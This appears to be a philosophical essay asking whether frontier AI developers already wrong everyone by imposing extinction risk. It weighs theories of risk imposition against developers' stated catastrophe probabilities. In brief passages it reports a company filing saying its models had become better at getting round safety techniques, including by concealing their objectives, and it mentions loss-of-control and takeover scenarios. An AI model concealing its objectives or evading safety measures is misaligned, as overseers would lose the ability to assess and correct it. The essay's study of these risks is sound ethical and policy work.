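# Whether frontier AI development already wrongs the world's population

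## The argument that a risk can wrong people before anything goes wrong

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some of their leaders and researchers have said publicly that the kind of systems they are trying to build could kill every human being, and they continue to build them. Exposing people to that risk might already wrong them, even if the systems turn out to be harmless. Philosophers call the general problem risk imposition, which means acting in a way that makes harm to other people more likely.

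In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström's passenger politely declines. For someone with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens expected life by nearly five months, far more than the five minutes saved.

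In a variation of this case, the driver says nothing, accelerates, and lands cleanly on the far side. Everyone is unhurt and gets home five minutes early. The passengers still seem to have a complaint against him, and it isn't only about fright, since they would have one even if all three had been asleep. But it is hard to say what the complaint is about, because nothing bad happened to them.

### Harming, wronging and acting wrongly

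Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, gives a starker example. A woman goes into her sleeping housemate's room, points a gun at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and the woman never does it again. If the housemate finds out, she may be distressed, buy a lock or move out, and those would be harms. But she might never find out, and without those harms the case is one of pure risk imposition. Bowen assumes that everyone will agree the shooter's act matters morally, and asks whether it matters because it harms the sleeper.

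Bowen uses a standard definition of harm, on which an event harms a person if and only if it leaves her worse off, all things considered, than she would have been without it. By that test the roulette does not harm the sleeper, because her life goes just as it would have gone. The taxi passengers are if anything slightly better off. Some philosophers answer that risk is itself a harm, for instance because it frustrates people's desire not to be at risk. Bowen argues that risk is never harmful, or is harmful in only a small range of the cases where it matters, so something else must explain why it matters.

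Wronging someone means violating a claim she holds against you. This differs from harming her, and either can happen without the other. In *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, Slavny (2025) describes a man, Ali, who sets off an explosion in a quarry far from any hiking trail, where he has no reason to expect anybody. The blast injures a paraglider whom an unforeseeable storm has blown in from miles away. Ali has harmed the paraglider but not wronged them. In a variant, hikers often pass through, Ali puts up no fence, and a hiker called Bea comes into mortal danger but luckily escapes the explosion. Ali has not injured Bea, but on Slavny's view he is at fault in relation to her, because he could foresee danger to people like her and had no good reason to leave them exposed to it.

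A person can act wrongly without wronging anyone. A man who lets a great painting rot in his cellar may be acting wrongly, though nobody in particular can complain of it. Slavny notes that the victim of a wrong can usually make demands of the wrongdoer, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation. One act can also wrong many people. A driver who causes a pile-up can be at fault toward each person in it, and Slavny allows that an agent can be at fault toward victims whose identity and exact number he does not know. So the size of the world's population does not in principle prevent someone from wronging all of it.

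Philosophers define wronging in more than one way, and the definition affects how much must be proved about the taxi driver. On Joel Feinberg's definition, which Rowe quotes in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, one person wrongs another when his indefensible conduct violates the other's right. Conduct is indefensible when it has neither a justification nor an excuse. Rowe also gives a contractualist definition, on which X wrongs Y by failing to treat Y as someone to whom X owes a justification. On Feinberg's definition, the driver wrongs his passengers only if they have a right against the risk. Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept that people have such a right but meet notorious puzzles when they try to spell out what it involves. A contractualist can instead start by asking how the driver could justify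 himself to each passenger.

### Whose evidence, and at what moment

If the driver wronged his passengers even though the outcome was fine, the judgement has to be evidence-relative, meaning that it depends on the evidence he had rather than on how things turned out. Häggström gives a historical example on a larger scale. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists had some lingering doubt about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them examined the problem and, in a report dated 1946, concluded that ignition was very unlikely but that further work was "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. The test therefore posed no such risk in fact, but it did pose one given what the people in charge knew. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company wrote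 that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, called for further research, and released it.

Russian roulette has the same structure. Once the cylinder stops turning, the bullet is either in line with the barrel or it is not, and the probability describes what the shooter knows about the gun. By a purely factual standard, she would do nothing wrong whenever the chamber was empty.

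One can also assess a person's interests either ex ante, by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what actually happens to her. Bowen illustrates the difference with someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that she has developed an allergy that causes a reaction half the time. Ex ante, she faces an even chance of a reaction, even though she doesn't know about the allergy. Ex post, she either has a reaction or does not. The taxi passengers have no complaint ex post, but they have one ex ante, since the driver gave them a 1% chance of death and only five minutes in return. With human extinction, people can press only the ex ante complaint, because nobody would be left to complain in the outcome where they would have most to complain about.

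The two distinctions are not the same. A person's prospects depend on whose evidence we use to estimate them. If the driver knows that his brakes are worn and the passengers do not, their chances are worse given his evidence than given theirs. His evidence is the relevant one for judging whether he wronged them.

### The argument and the replies to it

Applied to AI companies, the reasoning runs as follows.

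1. The work of frontier developers gives everyone a substantial chance of dying.
2. The developers know this, or believe it.
3. Imposing such a chance on people wrongs them, unless they consent or the imposer has an adequate justification.
4. The people of the world have not consented, and the developers have no adequate justification.
5. So the developers are wronging everyone now, and owe them something for it.

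The support for premise 2 comes from the developers' own staff. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

In public debate the argument is often shorter and conditional. In *Dear AI Companies*, a June 2026 post, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that if the companies truly believe their products might directly lead to widespread harm, even human extinction, the only morally valid response is to stop at once and try to stop every other laboratory too. Newport himself doubts the danger. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, written after Hubinger's statement, he denied that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but told readers they should still be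 angry.

His position exposes a gap between premises 1 and 2. Suppose the roulette player sincerely believes that her gun is loaded, but anyone who looked at it could see that it is a toy. She has revealed something ugly about herself, but whether she has also wronged the sleeper is open to dispute. On an evidence-relative standard, she has put the sleeper at no risk. Similarly, if the evidence did not support a substantial chance of catastrophe, a developer's belief in one would reflect badly on the developer but would not make premise 1 true. Developers know their systems better than most outsiders do, so their belief is some evidence for premise 1, but the argument still needs the premise itself to be true.

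Sceptics about extinction, such as Newport, reject premise 1. Others accept the danger but place it in the future. Hubinger himself added that the deadly risk does not come from present models, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. If so, a developer today is like a driver speeding toward the bridge with time left to brake, and one can doubt whether he has yet imposed the risk of the jump. A single company can also object to premise 1 on the grounds that its rivals would carry on without it, so its own work adds little to the total risk. The reply that the probabilities are unsettled applies to both premises 1 and 2. If nobody has good grounds for any particular figure, it is unclear what developers know, or how they could know that the chance is substantial.

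Anyone who thinks there is no wrong without harm will reject premise 3. So will those who reply that each person's risk is small. People constantly impose slight risks of death on one another, for instance by driving to work, and few would say that every such trip wrongs the pedestrians along the way. But a risk above 10% is not slight, so defenders of this reply have to divide the total somehow, by year or by company.

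One reply to premise 4 is that expected benefits, such as medical advances and new wealth, might justify the risk. A developer might also argue that permission from governments can stand in for the consent of individuals. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell said at a summit in New Delhi in February that it is a total dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026).

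A reader could accept all four premises and still hesitate over the end of the conclusion. Slavny says that victims of a wrong are usually entitled to demand something, which allows exceptions, and it is far from obvious what an apology or compensation to eight billion people would involve.

### How far the taxi resembles an AI company

Writing in August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compares the taxi driver with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, deciding whether to release the model. Both have a benign aim and must weigh it against a possible disaster whose harm would be many orders of magnitude greater than the good they hope to do. Häggström names three differences between the cases and holds that each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is more convincing for some of the differences than for others.

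The taxi passenger knows the probability, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Decision theorists call a choice with known probabilities a decision under risk and one without them a decision under uncertainty, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that, strictly speaking, almost all real decisions are of the second kind. An unknown probability might be lower than 1% as well as higher, so ignorance favours restraint only when combined with a rule about the burden of proof. Häggström's rule is that developers should convincingly demonstrate that the risk is small before they deploy a model. The encyclopedia's example of an aircraft engine with a suspected defect makes such a rule seem sensible, since it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off with a bad one. But delaying a flight does little harm, and someone who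 expects AI to cure diseases will say that delaying AI does a great deal.

The stakes are also larger on both sides. The taxi holds four people and the Earth eight billion, while five minutes is insignificant beside the good that GPT-5 might do. Häggström takes this as a further reason for restraint, but the comparison seems to point the other way when made per person. Each person stands to lose her life in either case, but the possible gain from AI is greater. Even if the taxi carried everyone alive, each person would gain only five minutes, far less than AI developers hope to deliver. For the larger stakes to justify more restraint, Häggström would have to count something beyond the individual deaths, such as the rest of the biosphere or the generations that would never exist. He mentions both, but says he has come to find arguments from future generations an impractical detour when the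 people in danger include "you and me and all our loved ones". He also thinks Altman's case is worse than the driver's because he puts the present risk from AI well above 1%.

The clearest of the three differences is permission. The driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström does not think that medicine's rule of informed consent carries over neatly to a project that affects everybody, so the comparison leaves open what asking would require. The altered case, in which the driver jumps without asking, removes this difference and is therefore a better model for an argument about wronging.

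Häggström also argues that the companies' safety tests cannot establish that a powerful model is safe. He concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to keep building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not one day kill everyone. This does not imply that the companies wrong each person alive. Someone could accept his conclusion purely because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and deny that anyone now living has a complaint. Häggström comes closest to saying that everyone is wronged when he writes that proceeding without clear democratic consent "seems like an injustice against all of us", but he is referring to the upheaval in work and society that he expects even if AI kills no one.

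The two claims also call for different responses. Häggström wants the public to tell the companies to stop and wants strict regulation, first in the United States and then through binding international agreements. If the five-step argument is sound, each person also has a claim for the risk already imposed on her, and she would still have that claim if development stopped tomorrow.

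## What developers have said about the chance of catastrophe

The evidence that developers know or believe that their work is dangerous (premise 2) comes from interviews, social media posts and, since October 2026, a document that Anthropic filed with a financial regulator. Some speakers publicly stated a probability of catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale. Others said only that the danger is real, and a few denied it.

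The best-known joint statement is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. Their signatures show that the heads of three frontier developers took extinction seriously by then. They don't show how likely the three thought it was, because the statement gives no probability and someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could still rank it alongside nuclear war.

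Later that year, on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. His estimate covered the danger from the AI itself, from people or states misusing it, and from societies failing to cope with it. In 2025 he told the news site Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a remark Axios repeated a year later in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

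### Coxon's resignation and the replies to it

Such figures mostly concerned specialists until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on the social network X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt they had to win the race, because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly.

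Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In passages Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

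Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and in the same reply gave his estimate of more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (get it to act as people intend) and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, gave no number. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity.

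Hubinger knows his own beliefs better than anyone else does. Coxon and Marks were mostly describing their colleagues' beliefs, which are harder to judge from outside. Both were well placed to hear private conversations, but people who are worried may also hear more from others who are worried. A researcher might also sincerely say that AI "could" kill everyone while putting the chance at one in ten thousand. Of the three men, only Hubinger made clear that his own estimate was not that low.

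### The heads of the companies

When a reporter stopped him in Washington on 30 July 2026, Altman called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" but would not give a number or even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He said anyone willing to put an exact number on it must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

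Six weeks later, with Coxon's posts in the news, an interviewer for Fortune asked Altman about a 10% chance of extinction. He said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (2026) quotes him as adding that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", the companies bear a tremendous responsibility and must not let profit or ego get in the way. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he called a 10% risk by the end of the decade unacceptable and said OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. In a *Vanity Fair* interview, summarised in Chinese in 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, he called the chance of AI ending civilisation "non-zero".

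These remarks are consistent if Altman thinks the chance is small, that nobody can measure it, and that a 10% chance would be reason enough to stop. But they conflict with Hubinger's estimate, which covers AI from every developer, including OpenAI. If the estimate is right, the industry as a whole is already taking a risk that Altman calls unacceptable, and he would have to show that OpenAI contributes little to it.

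Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research and joined its board that September, has gone further than Altman. He said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Google DeepMind's leaders have been more guarded. In October 2026 Hassabis, by then the company's chair, said recent break-ins by AI agents were just the beginning and warned of critical disruptions unless security improves, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). On extinction, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that giving a number would be false precision, but that the chance was not zero and probably not negligible. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the company, told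 a summit in October 2026 that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Turner had left by then, so his estimate is poor evidence of what Google DeepMind's present leaders believe.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the probability that AI brings about catastrophe, which the industry calls "p(doom)", at between 10% and 20% (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but he attached no probability to them. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

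Amodei's warnings have become more urgent, though he has not given a new estimate of the chance of catastrophe. In September 2026 he said in an interview, "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). The same month he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026).

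### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. American companies must file one with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and include a section on "risk factors". By Ortutay's count, Anthropic's section took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. It ran to almost 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

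One sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), received most of the attention. In it, the company wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic said the danger would arise if developers failed to build and run such systems with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, particularly if the systems were misused, weaponised or highly autonomous.

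Anthropic reported that people, including some of its own, had raised concerns, but did not write that the company shared them. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company was playing the danger down quite a lot. Elsewhere Anthropic wrote in its own voice that "there is a risk" of increasingly autonomous systems taking harmful actions independently and at scale, and conceded that its safeguards were incomplete. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that its models had also become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well aligned they are might decline as a result. It also raised the possibility that the whole insurance industry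 could not cover the losses from a catastrophic incident.

None of this amounts to a probability. Securities rules require a company to describe the important risks of buying its shares, but not to say how likely each one is. The company's lawyers also have good reason to list remote risks, since investors can sue over an omitted risk but rarely complain about an unnecessary one. The same section of Anthropic's prospectus covers the loss of key staff, shortages of computing power and local opposition to data centres. A reader cannot tell from the list whether Anthropic thinks extinction is more or less likely than any of these.

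The harm is also different, because risk factors concern harm to shareholders. Anthropic warned, for example, that a serious accident with another company's AI could hurt its business by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation. The rules don't require companies to say whether the public has a complaint about being exposed to the accident.

Still, the prospectus is a formal statement by the company, unlike the posts on X. After filing it, Anthropic could hardly claim that it was unaware of the concern or that only outsiders held it. The filing shows that the company had notice of a possible catastrophe, but not how likely the company thought it was.

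### Why the figures cannot simply be compared

Set side by side, the main estimates turn out to be answers to different questions.

| Speaker and date | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10 to 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Musk, over several years | 10 to 20% | "Doom" | None given |
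| Altman, July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years |
| Turner, October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Next ten years |

Amodei may not be more pessimistic than Hubinger about survival, even though his figure is 25% and Hubinger's is 10%, because things could go really badly without killing everyone. In a post reported by Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, Altman named two ways AI could go very wrong. Humans could lose control of it, or a single person, company or country could use it to dominate everyone else. Most people would consider a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe, but its subjects might live long lives. Journalists often drop this distinction. Nolan, for example, describes Amodei's range as the probability that AI destroys humanity,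 which is narrower than what Amodei said in 2023.

Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how the question is worded. In his April 2023 post *My views on “doom”*, Christiano gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in that time, by whatever route. Any of the three could be reported as his "p(doom)". Premise 1 is about each person's chance of dying, so only estimates of death bear on it directly.

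Hubinger and Coxon also spoke of different periods, Hubinger of the next decade, which runs to 2036, and Coxon of the time until the end of this decade. People soon merged the two in public discussion. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates the quote as a chance of destruction by 2030. The 10% risk that Altman called unacceptable was also a risk by the end of the decade.

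Converting an estimate to a yearly rate shows what this does to it. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it *r*. Humanity then survives ten years with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁰. If the chance of extinction over the ten years is 10%, the chance of survival is 90%, so

(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.90, which gives *r* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105.

A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year. The rate is slightly above 1% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. Hubinger said "over" 10%, so his estimate implies a higher rate. A 10% chance between September 2026 and the end of 2030 would be about 2.4% a year. Turner's one in three over ten years is about 4% a year. Amodei's 25% cannot be converted to a yearly rate, because he named no period. Spread over ten years it would be 2.8% a year, and over fifty years a little under 0.6%.

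Yearly rates are useful because safety regulators usually set their limits per year. But the risk is almost certainly not constant, and Hubinger himself does not accept that it is, since he says that present models do not carry the deadly risk. If the risk were zero for five years and constant for the next five, his 10% would imply about 2.1% a year in the second period. The 1.05% is therefore an average over the decade and not an estimate of the risk in 2026.

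One can also count the risk by release instead of by year. Häggström supposes that a company considers a 2% chance of extinction acceptable for one new model. It would presumably think the same of the next model, and so would its competitors. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct, so a risk that sounds tolerable for one release can be intolerable as a general policy.

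Some warnings are also conditional. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. The overall probability of this outcome is the product of three chances: that someone builds superintelligence without that alignment, that humans then lose control of it, and that most people die as a result. With made-up values of 50%, 80% and 50%, the product is 20%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could agree with Christiano and still put the chance of catastrophe this decade close to zero.

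Hubinger's estimate has no such condition, so it must already include his guesses about whether companies will slow down, researchers will solve alignment and governments will step in. Turner said explicitly that the outcome "depends on what we do next". Unconditional estimates are therefore hard to use in judging the developers' conduct, because a researcher who expects governments to halt development in time might give a low figure while thinking the present course extremely dangerous. Expecting others to intervene would not excuse that course, just as the taxi driver could not excuse his run at the bridge by saying that a passenger would probably pull the handbrake.

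### What a stated probability can prove

A stated probability is good evidence of what the speaker believes, and belief affects how we judge conduct. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. To cause a death knowingly, a person must be aware that death is practically certain. A developer who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction and carries on is therefore knowingly exposing people to what he considers a serious risk, though he is not knowingly killing anyone. Whether he is reckless depends on whether the risk is real and whether he has a justification for taking it. Someone who shares LeCun's view could at most be negligent, for failing to see a danger he should have recognized from the evidence.

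This assumes the speakers mean what they say. Critics suspect their statements are marketing, while Coxon thinks executives understate their fears in public. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be poor marketing, and I see no good reason to doubt his sincerity.

Inside a lab, Axios notes, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If so, Hubinger's belief may be closer to "nobody can rule this out" than to a measured one in ten. That would make the number less informative but would do little to excuse the conduct, since someone who has no idea whether a gun is loaded should not fire it at a person who is asleep.

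The same statements are weak evidence of the true risk. Shendruk objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and there is indeed no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate. Developers' inside knowledge gives their judgement some extra weight, especially on how fast capabilities are growing. But people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment, so alignment researchers are not a fair sample of informed opinion. They also talk to one another, so several estimates between 10% and 20% are not independent. Insiders also disagree. Altman, who has access to OpenAI's unreleased models, called the odds very low.

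An employee's estimate also does not bind the company. Hubinger wrote "I personally", and a bank is not committed to its chief economist's forecast. But Anthropic employs Hubinger to study this danger. Its leaders may reject his estimate that the chance is above one in ten, but they need a better reason than that he was speaking for himself. Amodei's range is better evidence of the company's view because he runs the company, although he also gave the range as his own opinion and for a broader set of disasters.

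Premise 2 is easier to establish for Anthropic than for OpenAI or Meta, partly because people at Anthropic have been more willing to give numerical estimates. A company shouldn't be able to escape blame by keeping quiet, and on an evidence-relative standard it can't, because blame depends on the evidence its leaders have, whether or not they publish a probability.

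## What the main accounts of wrongful risk imply for AI development

Suppose that the evidence supports about a 10% chance of human extinction over the next decade, and that developers' present work contributes to it. Both points are open to dispute. But even someone who grants them can doubt that developers are wronging anybody, because philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful to impose a risk (premise 3). Their accounts have mostly the same implications for drunk driving and Russian roulette, but differ more in what they imply about AI, because nobody can escape this danger and most of the people in danger do not know about it.

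It helps to apply each account to one person, such as a thirty-year-old woman who farms in northern Ghana, has no internet connection and has never heard of Anthropic. She can expect to live another forty years. Do the companies that build frontier AI wrong her today?

### People who do not know about the risk

One common complaint about risk is that it frightens people. If that were the only way risk wronged people, AI developers would be wronging a small minority, many of whom work in AI. Coxon's posts reached little more than 1% of the world's population overnight, more than two billion people do not use the internet, and more than 600 million are under five years old. The farmer, who isn't frightened, would have a much weaker complaint than Coxon, and a company could wrong fewer people by keeping its risk estimates secret.

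People seem to have a stronger complaint about a risk when they don't know they are exposed to it. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, describe janitors in San Francisco in March 2020 whose contractors had not told them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the offices they were cleaning. Office staff in tech and finance had full information. One cleaner in a similar position said she would not have gone to her shift if she had known. Her ignorance strengthened her complaint because it took away her chance to stay at home.

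If a developer told the farmer about the danger, she could protest or press her government to act, but she could not avoid it by skipping a shift, as the cleaner could. Secrecy therefore adds less to her complaint than to the cleaner's. But she may have a complaint even if secrecy adds nothing to it. In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, Rowe describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian. The pedestrian never notices her, but Rowe thinks that on several plausible accounts she still wrongs him. To show that developers wrong the farmer in the same way, one has to identify something about the risk that matters to her regardless of what she knows or feels.

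### Worse prospects

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, proposes that exposure to risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury that may follow. On her view, people have an interest in safe prospects, and someone who worsens their prospects sets back that interest even if no injury follows. As Bowen reads her, Finkelstein grounds this interest in people's desire not to be at risk. The farmer has no desires about AI in particular, but she wants to be safe from violent death. A company can frustrate that desire without her knowledge, just as a thief can frustrate her desire to keep her savings before she discovers the theft.

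Bowen uses a crude measure to show how large such a harm might be. If an electric shock does 100 units of harm, a 50% chance of it does 50. By this measure, a 10% chance of dying in the next ten years harms the farmer by about three and a half years of life, since such a death would take away about 35 of her remaining 40 years. If the developers have no justification for harming her in this way, they already wrong her.

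On a desire-based account of harm, frontier AI developers might not wrong everyone they put at risk. Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, points out that people can prefer a risky situation to a safe one. A man with a fatal illness might welcome a gamble on powerful AI because he hopes for a cure, so on this account the risk would not harm him.

Perry's main objection is that risk does not harm the farmer either. If the decade passes, AI kills nobody, and she lives to seventy, her life is not missing the three and a half years she supposedly lost. An observer who knew the future would have seen that AI was never going to kill her. According to a student essay in Lex Loci (2013), Finkelstein replies that this objection succeeds only if injuries are the only harms that deserve compensation, which she denies. Bowen's better answer is that an observer could know every relevant fact about the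 laboratories today without knowing the outcome, and on that observer's evidence the farmer's prospects would be worse.

A more serious difficulty is that people normally want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury, so a risk that never injures them frustrates that desire without making them worse off. Bowen illustrates this with Dan, who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If the snow falls but Dan never goes skiing, he seems to have gained nothing. Perry similarly separates core interests, such as not being injured, from secondary interests that matter because they protect the core ones. On his view, a setback to a secondary interest is not a harm.

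Bowen also raises a problem with adding the harm of risk to the harm of injury. Suppose two people face chances of 50% and 25% of the same electric shock, which does 100 units of harm, and both get it. If risk is itself a harm, the first has suffered 150 units in total and the second 125, which is hard to believe. Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each suffers 100 in total. But then the same shock makes the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has since defended the desire-based account against several objections, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular.

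Finkelstein's account is also hard to apply to AI. It treats a person's risk as an objective fact, namely how often the harm happens to people who are relevantly like her. A doctor can estimate the risk of a heart attack that way. But nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence, so no such frequency exists for anyone.

Even if Finkelstein is mistaken, the developers may still be wronging the farmer. Perry rejects Finkelstein's explanation of why putting people at risk can wrong them, but he agrees that it can. He thinks people can have rights that protect their secondary interests, including a right that others not put them at risk.

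### Fewer safe options

John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, thinks that risk wrongs people by taking away some of their worthwhile options. On his view, a person needs an adequate range of such options to lead an autonomous life. He compares imposing a risk to setting a hidden trap on a path, which removes the option of walking there safely, even for a walker who goes another way and never learns of the trap. On this account, then, a risk can wrong people who are unaware of it.

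Oberdiek's account has trouble with a danger that is the same whichever option a person chooses. A trap makes one path worse than the others. But a farmer can plant maize or yams, and stay in her village or move to Accra, without changing her chance of dying because of AI. She has as many options as before, each somewhat worse. A defender of Oberdiek could say that she has lost all her safe options at once, since none is now free of the danger from AI. However, malaria and road accidents already meant that no option was free of danger, so the defender has to say how much risk makes an option unsafe.

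Oberdiek's account works better for long plans. Shea trees can take fifteen years or more to bear fruit. A farmer who plants them in 2026 never really had the option of harvesting them if AI kills everyone in 2034, but she had it all along if AI does not. Bowen makes the same point with an example in which a woman chooses between two doors, each of which leads to a further choice. A man secretly locks one door, but she takes the other and then makes the second choice freely. He has interfered with her first choice and only risked depriving her of the second. So a developer seems to risk taking away the farmer's harvest without yet having taken it.

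Bowen asks what valuable option the roulette player takes from her sleeping housemate, and it is hard to name one. A reviewer for Jotwell (2013), a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, imagines someone secretly pointing a revolver at you during dinner and pulling the trigger on an empty chamber. Once the moment has passed, the reviewer writes, "Your options return to where they were." This objection is weaker in the case of AI, because the risk is supposed to last for years and the farmer's options have not yet returned to where they were.

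Maria Paola Ferretti, a political philosopher, avoids some of this by measuring freedom as the whole set of options a person can combine. One could extend her idea to say that the farmer is less free whenever she is less likely to be able to carry out her long-term plans. But that amounts to saying that the farmer's prospects are worse, which is Finkelstein's complaint again.

Bowen also notes that babies and people in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease have no autonomous choices to lose. Playing roulette with either would still plainly matter morally. An account of extinction risk based on lost choices is therefore at best incomplete, because it leaves out every infant.

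Oberdiek's second idea fits AI much better. He says that someone who imposes a risk on another person claims an authority over her life that belongs to her. A company does this when it decides for the farmer that her family's future is worth risking. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that the problem with powerful companies and employers is that they actually have such power, not merely that they presume to have it.

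### Depending on someone else's decision

The philosopher Aaron James holds that people have an interest in controlling the risks they bear. One way to respect that interest is to let them decide whether to put a gun to their own heads. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the control held by the person who imposes the risk matters too. They borrow the idea of domination from republican political theory, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The man is unfree because his master, though unlikely to interfere, could do so whenever he chose.

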